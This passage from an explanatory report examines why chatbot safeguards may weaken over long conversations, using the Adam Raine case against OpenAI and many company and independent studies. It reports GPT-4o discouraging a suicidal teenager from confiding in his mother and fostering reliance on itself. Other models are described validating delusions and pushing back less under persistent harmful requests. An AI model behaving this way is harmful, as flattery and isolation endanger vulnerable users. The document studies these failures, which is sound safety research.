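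For the last column, Anthropic used real conversations about mental health, suicide or self-harm that users had shared through its feedback button. Older Claude models had written the replies, some of which were inappropriate. Anthropic gave a newer model each conversation up to some point and had it continue, a technique called prefilling. Because nothing in the context shows that a different model wrote the earlier replies, the new model treats them as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

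The test therefore measures how well the new model recovers when it takes over a conversation that may already have gone wrong. Anthropic states that the result does not indicate how likely Claude is to respond well from the start of a chat. A model could score badly even if its own conversations almost never reached that state, or it could recover well but often make the first mistake.

Both abilities matter over many turns. If a model has a 36% chance of recovering at each reply after a mistake, a run of bad replies will last 2.8 replies on average (1/0.36). At 91%, it will last 1.1. This assumes that the chance of recovering stays the same at every reply, which is probably too optimistic, since each bad reply adds to the context that the model tends to match. A model can also give a bad reply after a good one. On 27 March, ChatGPT warned Adam of serious danger and hours later discouraged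 him from confiding in his mother.

Recovery also seems to depend on the subject. Anthropic ran a similar test for sycophancy, in which Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37%. Unlike in the earlier test, Anthropic had not picked out conversations with inappropriate replies, so some may have needed little correction. It still saw considerable room for improvement and blamed a trade-off between warmth and pushback. That trade-off is relevant to Adam's chats, where agreement and flattery caused much of the harm his parents allege.

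Anthropic's later results were mixed. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 94% for that model in multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. But *Section 8* links the improvement to updated graders, so some of it may reflect a change in grading. Anthropic then reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm.

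Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In multi-turn tests, it did about as well as Mythos 5. Safety in short exchanges can therefore get worse while safety in longer ones stays about the same, though these results cover harmful requests in general. Anthropic's standing instructions for its Claude app improved the results in both kinds of test.

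### What the companies' own tests cannot show

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide which conversations go into their tests, what counts as a good reply and which results to publish. Both have a commercial interest in good scores, although both have published unflattering ones. Without access to the conversations and grades, outsiders cannot check whether the graders were too lenient or whether a different selection of conversations would have changed how the models ranked.

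An automated grader's verdict can depend as much on the question it is given as on the conversation. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, used GPT-4o to judge whether a reply was safe and, separately, whether it contained enough information to answer the user's question about self-harm. A grader given only the second question would find no problem with a reply that withheld the information but told a suicidal teenager not to confide in his mother.

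OpenAI did not include emotional reliance in its standard safety tests for new models until October 2025. Its tests for self-harm instructions did not measure whether GPT-4o would encourage a user like Adam to rely on it instead of his family. In the first published results for emotional reliance, the August version of GPT-5 Instant avoided violations in 50.7% of the difficult test conversations, compared with 97.6% for the October version. Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in conversations that indicated emotional reliance.

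The companies also generally test the model by itself, whereas Adam used it within ChatGPT. OpenAI ran its 2026 tests without ChatGPT's classifiers and other safeguards, so the scores may overstate how often users see unsafe replies. But a test that starts with an empty memory would miss any harm that builds up over separate chats. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o between Adam's death in April and the card in August, so even the 73.5%, the most relevant score either company has published, may describe a somewhat different model from the one he used.

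## Why safety training might weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI wrote that parts of its model's safety training may degrade in long interactions, but it did not explain how. Only the context changes during a chat, so an explanation has to show how changes in its length or content make an unsafe reply more likely.

At least six mechanisms might weaken the effect of safety training as a conversation grows, and several could operate together. Most of the experiments on them used models other than GPT-4o, and many measured how well a model solved math problems or followed a formatting rule instead of how safely it behaved.

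### Training on short exchanges

Given a context, a language model assigns each possible reply *y* a probability, π(*y* | context), and the user sees a reply drawn at random from that distribution. The total probability of the safe replies is *s*(context). Roughly, safety training raises the average of *s* over the contexts developers train on, and developers rely on the improvement carrying over to other contexts.

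The average can be high even when *s* is low in long conversations. Suppose one training context in 1,000 is a long conversation, and a model always replies safely in the short ones but only half the time in the long ones. Its average is 99.95%, which is hard to tell from perfect. If the training includes no long conversations, a model that fails in all of them gets the same score as a model that never fails.

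Salmani and Lewis write in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) that most safety training uses short, single prompts and feedback on isolated replies. OpenAI has not published the mix of single prompts and longer conversations it used for GPT-4o. The suicide examples in its February 2025 Model Spec each had one message and one reply, which is consistent with training on single prompts, but the Model Spec is not the training data.

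The most direct evidence comes from a technique for adjusting how strongly a model follows an instruction. *DIAL* (2026) reports that after training only on single replies, the technique scored 0.65 points lower over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation than on the same requests asked alone. Putting earlier conversation before half the training requests made the drop smaller. This is causal evidence that short training examples can produce this kind of decline, although the technique does not involve refusing dangerous requests.

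If ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in Adam's case mainly because long conversations were unlike its training, a long chat about geometry should have weakened them too. An intimate chat about despair might have been even less like the training.

### Fading instructions

OpenAI's standing instructions come at the start of the context and make up a shrinking share of it as a chat grows. When a model computes the next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. If all tokens got equal weight, 500 tokens of instructions would get half the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and under 2% in a context of 30,000.

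*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) tested whether instructions lose their effect as a conversation grows. The researchers gave two copies of the model LLaMA2-chat-70B different instructions and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they swapped in a test question and used software to check the answer. For example, they asked a model instructed to reply only in French what it would do in London as a tourist. Across 200 conversations, compliance fell significantly within the eight rounds, and the model began to follow the other copy's instructions.

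In a smaller model, the researchers found that attention to the instructions stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. They showed only that attention and compliance decline together, and they called a causal link a hypothesis. They also built a method that boosts attention to the instructions, and it compared well with two other ways of keeping a model compliant. So attention probably affects compliance, but the result does not prove that falling attention caused the original decline.

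Later work has mostly confirmed the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a study by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell systematically with conversation length across several kinds of model. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a model's word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, the reference model. The divergence leveled off, and reminding the model of the user's goal lowered the plateau. For one small Llama model, the estimated plateau fell from 20.4 to 17.6. However, the controlled test lasted only eight turns, so it is weak evidence about much longer conversations.

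Fading attention does not easily explain a failure of safety training, because that training is stored in the model's internal numbers, which are the same at every turn. Fading could weaken any safety rules in OpenAI's standing instructions, which are text at the top of the chat. It could also reduce the influence of something Adam had disclosed much earlier in a chat, so that an ambiguous message looked more innocent. But many of his messages in March were explicit enough to understand without much earlier context.

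### The model's own replies as a pattern to continue

If a model's last twenty replies were warm and agreeable, another such reply is a natural way to continue the conversation. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research showing that models give more weight to material in the conversation as it accumulates, until it can override patterns from their original training.

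*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of how models perform over several turns, tested them on 600 ordinary tasks, such as math problems and coding requests. A model received each task either whole, in one message, or in pieces from a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the task came in pieces.

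When GPT-4o received tasks in pieces over several messages, it kept only 58% of its single-message performance. On math problems, its score dropped from 93.8 to 67.9. When it received all the pieces in one message, it kept 94.5% of its performance overall, so breaking the tasks into pieces had not made them much harder to understand.

Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran every task ten times. Scores on good runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good runs and bad runs (the 10th percentile) grew by 112%. Models tended to answer before they had enough information and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers.

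A further test suggests that the earlier conversation caused part of the drop in performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the user gave the pieces one at a time, 76.6 when the user then restated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when they came in a single message with no conversation before it. GPT-4o had all the information in the last two cases, but when the user restated it, the context also contained a conversation that had often gone wrong.

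These results are weaker evidence of erosion than they may seem. The drop appeared in conversations of only two turns, and for GPT-4o it was about the same whether the user spread the task over two messages or eight. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the drop to a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean. If this is right, the effect matters most when a user's intentions are unclear, and by late March Adam's intentions were clear in many of his messages.

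Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones. They took 2,973 finished conversations of the same kind, from five models including GPT-4o, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

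Shortening the context might have caused the gain, so the researchers repeated the neutral word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Across the 264 conversations compared, the gain was 0.069 with short replacements and 0.068 with long ones, so the content of the model's replies mattered more than their length.

But the overall gain of 0.027 is small compared with the loss from spreading a task over several turns, which averaged about 0.19 across the five models. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the replies fixed about half of the failed conversations but made about 15% of the successful ones fail. A model's earlier replies can evidently help it as well as mislead it.

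The evidence that safety weakens as a conversation grows is suggestive. Salmani and Lewis had a simulated user pursue a harmful request through very long conversations. As these went on, a classifier generally rated more of the user's messages as safe, yet the share of safe replies kept falling. This would be expected if the model was building on its earlier concessions. They caution that a classifier can rate a message as safe even when it pursues the harmful goal.

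Imitation probably doesn't fully explain the weakening. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations with users who had experienced delusions. After controlling for how often a behavior had already appeared in the earlier replies, it found that 100 extra messages of context still reduced the share of replies that discouraged harm by about 4 percentage points.

If ChatGPT was continuing its own pattern with Adam, its unsafe replies should appear in runs within a chat, and any run should stop when he started a new chat. Researchers with his logs could also follow Li and colleagues in replacing ChatGPT's earlier replies with neutral text, then rerun one of Adam's messages and check whether the new reply is safer.

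### Drift away from the assistant character

Before safety training, a language model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. Later training teaches it to play one character, a helpful and harmless assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that this character is never fully defined, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. A long conversation might therefore shift the model toward a different character.

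*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher et al., 2026) looked for this inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers had the models play 275 characters and compared the activations. These differed most by how much the character resembled the assistant. Consultants and reviewers were among the most similar to it, and ghosts and bards were among the least. The researchers subtracted the average activations for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

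They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing. All three drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever of the three programs played the user. Messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability were among those most likely to precede a reply far from the assistant end.

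Distance from the assistant end did not always make a model harmful, but it made harm more likely. In a separate test, the position of a model's first reply had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful replies on the next turn. To check that the position was a cause, the researchers set a minimum for it:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position along it, and *τ* is the minimum. The formula raises any position below *τ* to *τ* and leaves the rest unchanged. In two of the models, this cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

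Two of their case studies are the closest experimental parallel to Adam's chats. In one, Qwen presented itself to an increasingly isolated user as a constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. In the other, Llama eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with the minimum in place, both models suggested contact with other people. On 27 March, ChatGPT instead proposed that its conversation with Adam be the first place where someone really saw him. The resemblance is close, but the case studies are a few chosen conversations with simulated users, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure GPT-4o's activations.

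The same study also contains evidence against slow, cumulative drift. The content of the user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. In one example, practical questions brought Qwen back to its usual range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

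If GPT-4o worked the same way, its replies to Adam would have been worst when he wrote about despair and better when he returned to schoolwork, however long the conversation had run. Opening a new chat would have helped less than OpenAI's account suggests, because a despairing first message alone could have shifted the model's behavior.

One advantage of drift in character as an explanation is that it allows a model to recognize danger and still respond badly. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) reports this combination in simulated conversations. When the researchers asked directly, models recognized a user's distress about equally well whether or not the user was also delusional. But two open models almost stopped intervening when the distress was part of a delusion. ChatGPT likewise identified Adam's suicidal thoughts on 10 March, more than two weeks before it urged him to keep a sign of his plans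 out of sight.

### Sycophancy from training on approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second program often learns to predict which replies people will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write replies that this program scores highly. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, notes that such programs favor agreeable replies and that an overly friendly model might affirm dangerous thinking.

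Training can greatly amplify a mild preference. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two equally good replies 60% of the time, or at odds of 1.5 to 1, and the untrained model is equally likely to write either. In a standard mathematical version of this training, the trained model's odds of writing the agreeable reply are 1.5ᵏ to 1, where *k* increases as the developer pushes harder for approval. If *k* were 10, a number chosen only for illustration, the model would write the agreeable reply about 58 times as often as the other.

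A model can be sycophantic in a short conversation, but a longer one gives it more of the user's opinions to agree with. Nicholls and colleagues cite a distinction between open praise and subtler mirroring of the user's worldview. When Adam wrote that his mother had said nothing about his injury, ChatGPT mirrored his view by treating her silence as confirmation of his worst fears. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) describes experiments in which a model's stated beliefs shifted as material built up in its context, without anyone trying to trick it.

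If sycophancy was the main cause, ChatGPT's replies should have depended more on the beliefs Adam expressed than on the length of the chat. The same bleak message should get a similarly bleak answer in a new chat, and an equally long conversation with a hopeful user should do little damage.

OpenAI's best-known problem with sycophancy came in late April 2025, when the company released an update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it because the model had become too sycophantic. Adam had died on 11 April, so the update could not have affected him. The episode shows how much an update could change the way GPT-4o responded to users, but it is not evidence about the version he used.

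The model may have had a milder form of the same problem all along. Nicholls and colleagues chose to test the original May 2024 version and still rated it among the riskier of five models in conversations with a fictional delusional user. This supports the idea that early GPT-4o was too ready to go along with a vulnerable person, but the study concerned delusions and doesn't show how the model would have answered someone who was suicidal.

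### Memory

The effects described so far occur within one chat, but Adam had many. If the facts that ChatGPT's memory feature carries into a new chat describe a close relationship, or the kind of conversation the user likes, the model may immediately respond as it did in earlier chats.

Memory could also have protected Adam. A saved note that he was 16 and had attempted suicide should have made an ambiguous question look more dangerous. Saltz and Leibowicz write that memory can track a person's progress, but it can also deepen dependency and carry harmful thinking from one conversation into the next. Its effect on Adam depends on what ChatGPT saved and how the model used it.

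A comparison by Moore and colleagues suggests indirectly that something outside the visible chat affects GPT-4o. They gave GPT-4o their participants' conversations without any memory and compared its new replies with the original ones, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Sycophantic behavior appeared in 62.2% of the original replies and 35.5% of the new ones. Behavior that facilitated harm appeared in 11.7% of the original replies and 6.7% of the new ones.

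Memory may explain part of the difference, but so may ChatGPT's standing instructions or a different model version. The researchers also picked these passages because the original replies were harmful, so new replies would probably look better anyway. To test memory properly, they would need to send the same first message to GPT-4o with and without the saved facts.

### How much of this applies to GPT-4o?

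The table separates experiments that changed the suspected cause from weaker kinds of support.

| Candidate | Strongest support | Tested on GPT-4o? | Tested on safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training examples | *DIAL*: longer training contexts reduced the decline | No | No |
| Fading instructions | Dongre and colleagues: reminders reduced the drift | No | No |
| The model's own replies | Li and colleagues, 2026: neutral replacements raised scores | Yes | No |
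| Drift from the assistant character | Lu and colleagues: limiting the drift reduced harmful replies | No | Yes |
| Sycophancy | The way approval-based training works | Seen in its replies, but the cause is untested | Not as a cause of erosion |
| Memory | The gap that Moore and colleagues found | Yes, but the gap has other possible causes | Yes, with the same problem |

The first four have causal evidence of some kind. None of the experiments changed the suspected cause in GPT-4o and then measured how safely it replied to a suicidal user, so as explanations of Adam's conversations all six are still conjecture. I would expect some mixture of sycophancy and the model's own earlier replies to matter most, 

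since both fit the excerpts and neither requires GPT-4o to have failed to notice the danger.

### A toy model of getting stuck

Some of these mechanisms have a feature in common: once the replies have gone wrong, the context helps to keep them wrong. A toy model with invented numbers shows how that alone can produce erosion. Suppose a chatbot is either in its ordinary register or in an unsafe one, meaning a manner of replying in which it tends to validate despair instead of challenging it. At each turn, it has a 2% chance of slipping into the unsafe register and, if it is already there, a 0.5% chance of returning. The chance that it is in the unsafe register after *n* turns is:

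0.8 × (1 − 0.975ⁿ)

The 0.8 is the long-run level, 2 / (2 + 0.5), and the 0.975 is 1 minus the sum of the two chances. The last column shows what happens if the chatbot is ten times as likely to recover.

| Turns | Unsafe register, 0.5% chance of returning | Unsafe register, 5% chance of returning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 50 | 57% | 28% |
| 100 | 74% | 29% |
| Long run | 80% | 29% |

This chatbot's chance of slipping is 2% at every turn, but it accumulates slips faster than it recovers from them. Its safety therefore erodes as the conversation grows, in addition to the greater exposure that comes with more turns. Short tests can mislead because the two chatbots look nearly the same after ten turns, but after 100 one is in the unsafe register about two and a half times as often as the other.

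Starting new chats greatly reduces the time spent in the unsafe register. In a single chat of 100 turns, the chatbot with the 0.5% chance of returning to the ordinary register spends about 51 turns in the unsafe one on average. If the user spreads the same 100 turns over ten chats that each start in the ordinary register, the average falls to about 10 unsafe turns in total. Memory would undo some of that benefit. Suppose that whenever a chat ends in the unsafe register, the next one has a 50% chance of starting there. After several ten-turn chats, the chance that a chat ends in the unsafe register would be about 29% instead of 18%.

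The model's biggest assumption is that the unsafe register persists whatever the user writes. Lu and colleagues found that a reply depends mostly on the latest message. This finding and Anthropic's recovery tests suggest that real language models leave the unsafe register more easily than the model assumes. With Claude Opus 4.1's 36% chance of returning, the long-run level would be only about 5%. With Opus 4.5's 10% chance in the sycophancy test, it would be about 17%.

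A 0.5% chance of returning is probably too low for Adam's chats as well. At that rate, the chatbot would stay in the unsafe register for 200 turns on average, but on 27 March, ChatGPT's warning and its advice not to confide in his mother came only hours apart. If both replies came from the same chat, GPT-4o was switching between safe and unsafe replies far more often than in the toy model.

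## Independent tests of chatbots in long conversations

Researchers outside the AI companies have tested whether chatbots become less safe as a conversation goes on, with mixed results. Chatbots became much less safe when a simulated user kept pushing for something harmful. When the simulated user was in distress, some models failed most often at the start of the conversation. None of the researchers tested GPT-4o in months of conversation with a suicidal teenager, so the results apply to Adam's case only by analogy.

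### Users who keep asking

Salmani and Lewis found the steepest declines in safe replies when they tested three openly available models. Each model talked to a second copy of itself that was told to keep pursuing one harmful request. One request was for specialized medical advice and the other was about weapons, so neither concerned self-harm. The table shows the share of replies that a classifier, Llama Guard, labeled safe.

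| Model | Request | 1st reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

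The first reply did not reliably predict how safe later ones would be. On the medical request, Llama began with a perfect score but ended up less safe than GPT-OSS. On the weapons request, a single-turn test would have shown no difference among the three models and no problem with any of them.

Most of the decline came early. Averaged over the six rows, the share of safe replies fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, or about 9 percentage points per reply. Over the next 45 replies it fell to 31%, or about 0.4 points per reply. So safety could fail even in a short conversation. If GPT-4o behaved like this with a persistent user, starting a new chat would have protected them for only a few turns.

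*TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves medically. Safety dropped within a single turn, as the share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then eased to 53.1% at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe reply, 61% later included an unsafe one. Having more replies in which to fail cannot explain this, because the failure rate per reply more than doubled. But the follow-up messages differed from the first one, and that may have mattered more than the extra turn.

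Models also recovered fairly often, giving a safe third reply in about a fifth of the conversations where the second was unsafe. That is far above the 0.5% chance of recovery in the toy model, though the user still has any information the model gave before it recovered.

Salmani and Lewis do not blame length alone. As their conversations grew, both the requests and the model's own concessions accumulated, and the experiment could not separate their effects from the effect of length. They also used only two requests and one automated grader. Their design resembles the moments when Adam asked again after ChatGPT had resisted, as on 21 March, much more than the nights when he was confiding in it.

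### Simulated crises based on real cases

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues simulated users in distress. They collected 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They included Adam's case under depression.

GPT-5 generated 2,160 scenarios from these cases, with users of different ages, genders and incomes. It wrote all the user's messages in advance, taking each user through clinical stages of increasing severity. The researchers fed the messages one at a time to four models, keeping the full conversation in context. Conversations averaged about 18 turns. GPT-5-mini then rated each reply as improving the user's situation, worsening it or making no difference.

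The researchers found that 54.8% of the harmful replies came in the first two stages, when users' distress was mostly indirect. This counts against the idea that safeguards work at first and fail later, but it doesn't show that they failed much more often early on. The suicide scenarios had three stages, the homicide scenarios five and the others four, so the first two stages made up 12 of the 24 stages across the six conditions. If each stage had a similar number of messages, a constant failure rate would have put about half of the harmful replies in those two stages.

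The rates for each stage are better evidence. The table shows the percentage of replies that made things worse. Euryale is a hobbyist-modified version of Llama that people often use for role-play.

| Stage | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 54.9 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 35.2 | 30.8 | 60.9 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 31.7 | 25.5 | 60.5 |
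| 5 (homicide only) | 7.9 | 47.7 | 34.4 | 86.5 |

Three of the four models got steadily safer through stage 4, even though the conversations were getting longer. GPT-5's rate of harmful replies fell by two-thirds.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report severe degradation at stage 5 in every model except GPT-5. The finding doesn't cover suicide, because only the homicide scenarios had a fifth stage. It may also be weak evidence that models fail late in a conversation, since most of the apparent collapse comes from comparing homicide with a mixture of easier subjects. Homicide was difficult from the start. Gemma made things worse in 60.9% of its replies across all the homicide stages, compared with 47.7% in the last one, and Llama's rate fell from 41.4% to 34.4%. Only Euryale did worse in the last stage than in the homicide scenarios overall.

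The grading may have exaggerated the early failures. The grader, GPT-5-mini, read a description of each scenario, including the expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. A friendly answer to an innocent first message can look negligent to a grader that already knows what harm to expect. The researchers recommend checking the grades against clinicians' grades.

As the conversations grew longer, they also became more severe, and users' messages became more explicit. Models may respond better to plain statements of distress, which could hide a harmful effect of length. One example from the last suicide stage suggests that plainness matters a lot. Late in the conversation, a user gave an indirect warning, describing how they were putting their affairs in order without mentioning death. Gemma praised this as practical and brave.

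This fits the contrast between ChatGPT's replies to Adam's indirect remark in December and to his explicit statements in March. The simulation does not explain why ChatGPT's replies in April, when his intentions were plain, were among the worst in the complaint. The researchers did not test GPT-4o, an older model that may not share the improvement in GPT-5.

### Conversations about suicide risk

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Most of the team works at Spring Health, a mental health company. One chatbot plays users who differ in their risk factors and in how openly they talk about suicide, using profiles the team developed with clinical guidance. Another program judges the conversations, and the combined results determine the tested chatbot's rating. The rating can be used to compare chatbots, but it cannot show whether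 a chatbot's replies got worse during a conversation.

The test also depends on how realistically a program can simulate someone in crisis. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians found the simulated users mostly realistic overall, but only somewhat realistic in how they communicated. The users' level of suicide risk usually came across as intended. Their openness about it exactly matched the instructions in only a minority of cases, though most mismatches were off by one category. This is a significant weakness because suicide risk is much harder for a chatbot to detect when a user hints at it than when they state it outright.

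Some models seldom invite users to keep talking in these conversations. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) tested the open model OLMo-2-32b over seven turns of disclosures. The model invited the user to keep talking in only 14% of its replies, and less often as the conversation went on. For users who disclosed past self-injury, an invitation was only 16% as likely after seven turns as on the first, though the evidence for this trend is fairly weak (p ≈ 0.08).

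Whether that counts as a decline in safety depends on whether a chatbot should redirect a suicidal user or keep talking to them. Adam's parents describe nearly the opposite pattern, in which the chatbot kept inviting him back.

A test that looks only for approval of self-harm would miss many other failures. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) compared mental health conversations that followed a fixed script with ones in which the user adapted to the model's replies. False certainty accounted for 56.5% of the violations with the script and 48.5% with the adaptive user. Another 12.1% of the violations involved dependence on the chatbot or language that set it apart from other relationships. Permissive language about self-harm occurred less often.

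### The same message with more history

The most useful studies for separating erosion from a change in the user's messages test the same message after different amounts of conversation. Nicholls and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and four newer models. One of the researchers had held a real ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5 while playing Lee, a fictional user who came to believe that reality was a simulation. The team then sent each model 12 test messages after none of that conversation, its first 50 turns, or all 116. They seem to count each side's message as a turn, so the full conversation probably had about 58 exchanges.

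People with psychology training rated the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as validating a delusion, and for safety, such as expressing concern or suggesting outside help. GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12, while its safety score fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15. With 50 turns of history, it endorsed hiding the user's beliefs from a psychiatrist, which resembles its advice to Adam not to open up to his mother.

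Two newer models instead became safer with more conversation history. GPT-5.2 Instant's safety score rose from 1.71 with no history to 2.71 after 50 turns, while its risk score fell from 0.33 to 0.04. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then slipped to 2.47 with the full conversation. Both models used the added history as evidence that something was wrong, and GPT-5.2 cited the user's earlier statements as reasons for concern. Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history, and its scores did not change significantly.

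This is the strongest independent evidence that a harmful conversation makes GPT-4o's later replies worse. It also suggests the model was weak to begin with, since a safety score of 0.71 out of 3 is poor for a first reply. But the test used the May 2024 version, and the only test message that hinted at suicide came after the full conversation. GPT-4o affirmed the user's metaphor for dying and did not recognize the danger, but the test has no reply from a short conversation to compare with this one.

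The experiment does not isolate the effect of length either, because the second half of the conversation was much more delusional than the first. The team collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history, and the raters knew how much history the model had read. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticizes the study for testing only five models and for using an adaptive script that could have been more controlled.

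Moore and colleagues replayed passages of up to 20 messages from real conversations, with up to 400 of the preceding messages added. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. These results are for GPT-5.4, a much newer model than the one Adam used.

The passages on discouraging self-harm came from only six people. The sample also changed as the researchers added more messages, because they could add 350 only to passages that came late enough in a conversation. For discouraging violence and for delusional behavior, they repeated the comparison with the same passages at every length. They do not report that check for self-harm, so some of the 11-point rise may come from the change in the sample.

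Changing the model had a larger effect than adding the messages. On the original short passages, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm in 70.0% of its replies and GPT-4o in 30.0%. Some messages in these passages did not call for such a reply, so the other 70% of GPT-4o's replies were not necessarily all failures. But both models answered the same messages, so the 40-point gap suggests that much of GPT-4o's weakness was present even without a long conversation history.

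Two other studies show that a model can respond more safely as a conversation continues. One of them, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), examines a single scripted 12-turn conversation in detail. Once the model began to intervene, it kept doing so and became more forceful, and by the twelfth turn it was urging the user to call emergency services. This resembles the way a model can imitate its own bad replies, but here the effect was helpful.

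*Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested models instructed to play a character. As the conversations went on, the models slipped out of character and their safety rose toward its usual level. If instructions fade over a conversation, a model told to behave recklessly may become safer, but one that relies on standing instructions to be careful may become less safe.

### How the designs differ

The table compares the four studies with the most detailed results by length or stage.

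| Study | User's messages | Length | Grader | Change as the conversation grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmani and Lewis | A model told to keep pursuing a harmful request | 51 replies | Llama Guard | All three models much less safe |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Written in advance by GPT-5, increasingly severe | About 18 turns | GPT-5-mini | Three of four models safer through stage 4 |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Role-played by a researcher, increasingly delusional | 0, 50 or 116 turns | People | GPT-4o worse, two newer models safer |
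| Moore and colleagues | Real users | Up to 20 messages, plus up to 400 earlier ones | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less |

In these studies, a model's first reply did not reliably predict how it would behave later. The findings differ on whether models become more or less careful as a conversation continues, and much of that difference probably comes from the kind of user. A hostile user keeps looking for a weak point and needs to find it only once, while a distressed user may give the model more and more reasons to be careful. Adam did some of both, and OpenAI and his parents disagree about how much each matters.

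The content of a conversation also affects how safe a chatbot's replies are. *Lost in Delusion* compared conversations with and without delusions in which users showed similar distress. When open models validated the user's feelings, 73–81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28–38% in the ones with distress alone. A test of the effect of length therefore has to hold content constant.

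Scripted users make models easier to compare because every model receives the same messages, but they can't react to the replies. Even if a reply would have persuaded a real user to call a friend, the next scripted message is the same as if the reply had failed. Adaptive users do react, but they make models harder to compare, because a model that replies badly gets a different and perhaps more dangerous conversation than one that replies well.

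None of these designs comes near the scale of Adam's use, which may have exceeded 300 messages in a day. Many of his messages could not have fit in a single context. Nicholls and colleagues give GPT-4o's limit as 128,000 tokens, and their 116-turn conversation took up about 30,000. At that rate, the model could have held roughly 500 turns at most, and the limit in ChatGPT may have been lower. Older messages could reach the model only through memory or some other summary of earlier chats.

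Saltz and Leibowicz list five levels at which one could assess a chatbot: a single turn, a conversation, several sessions, a whole account, and signals from outside the account. None of the four studies in the table covers more than a single conversation. Adam's parents allege harm that built up over several sessions and across his whole account.

Nearly all of the researchers also tested the models directly, without ChatGPT's memory, standing instructions or classifiers, so their results have the same limits as the companies' own tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is an exception. It compares direct access with the chat interfaces people use, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

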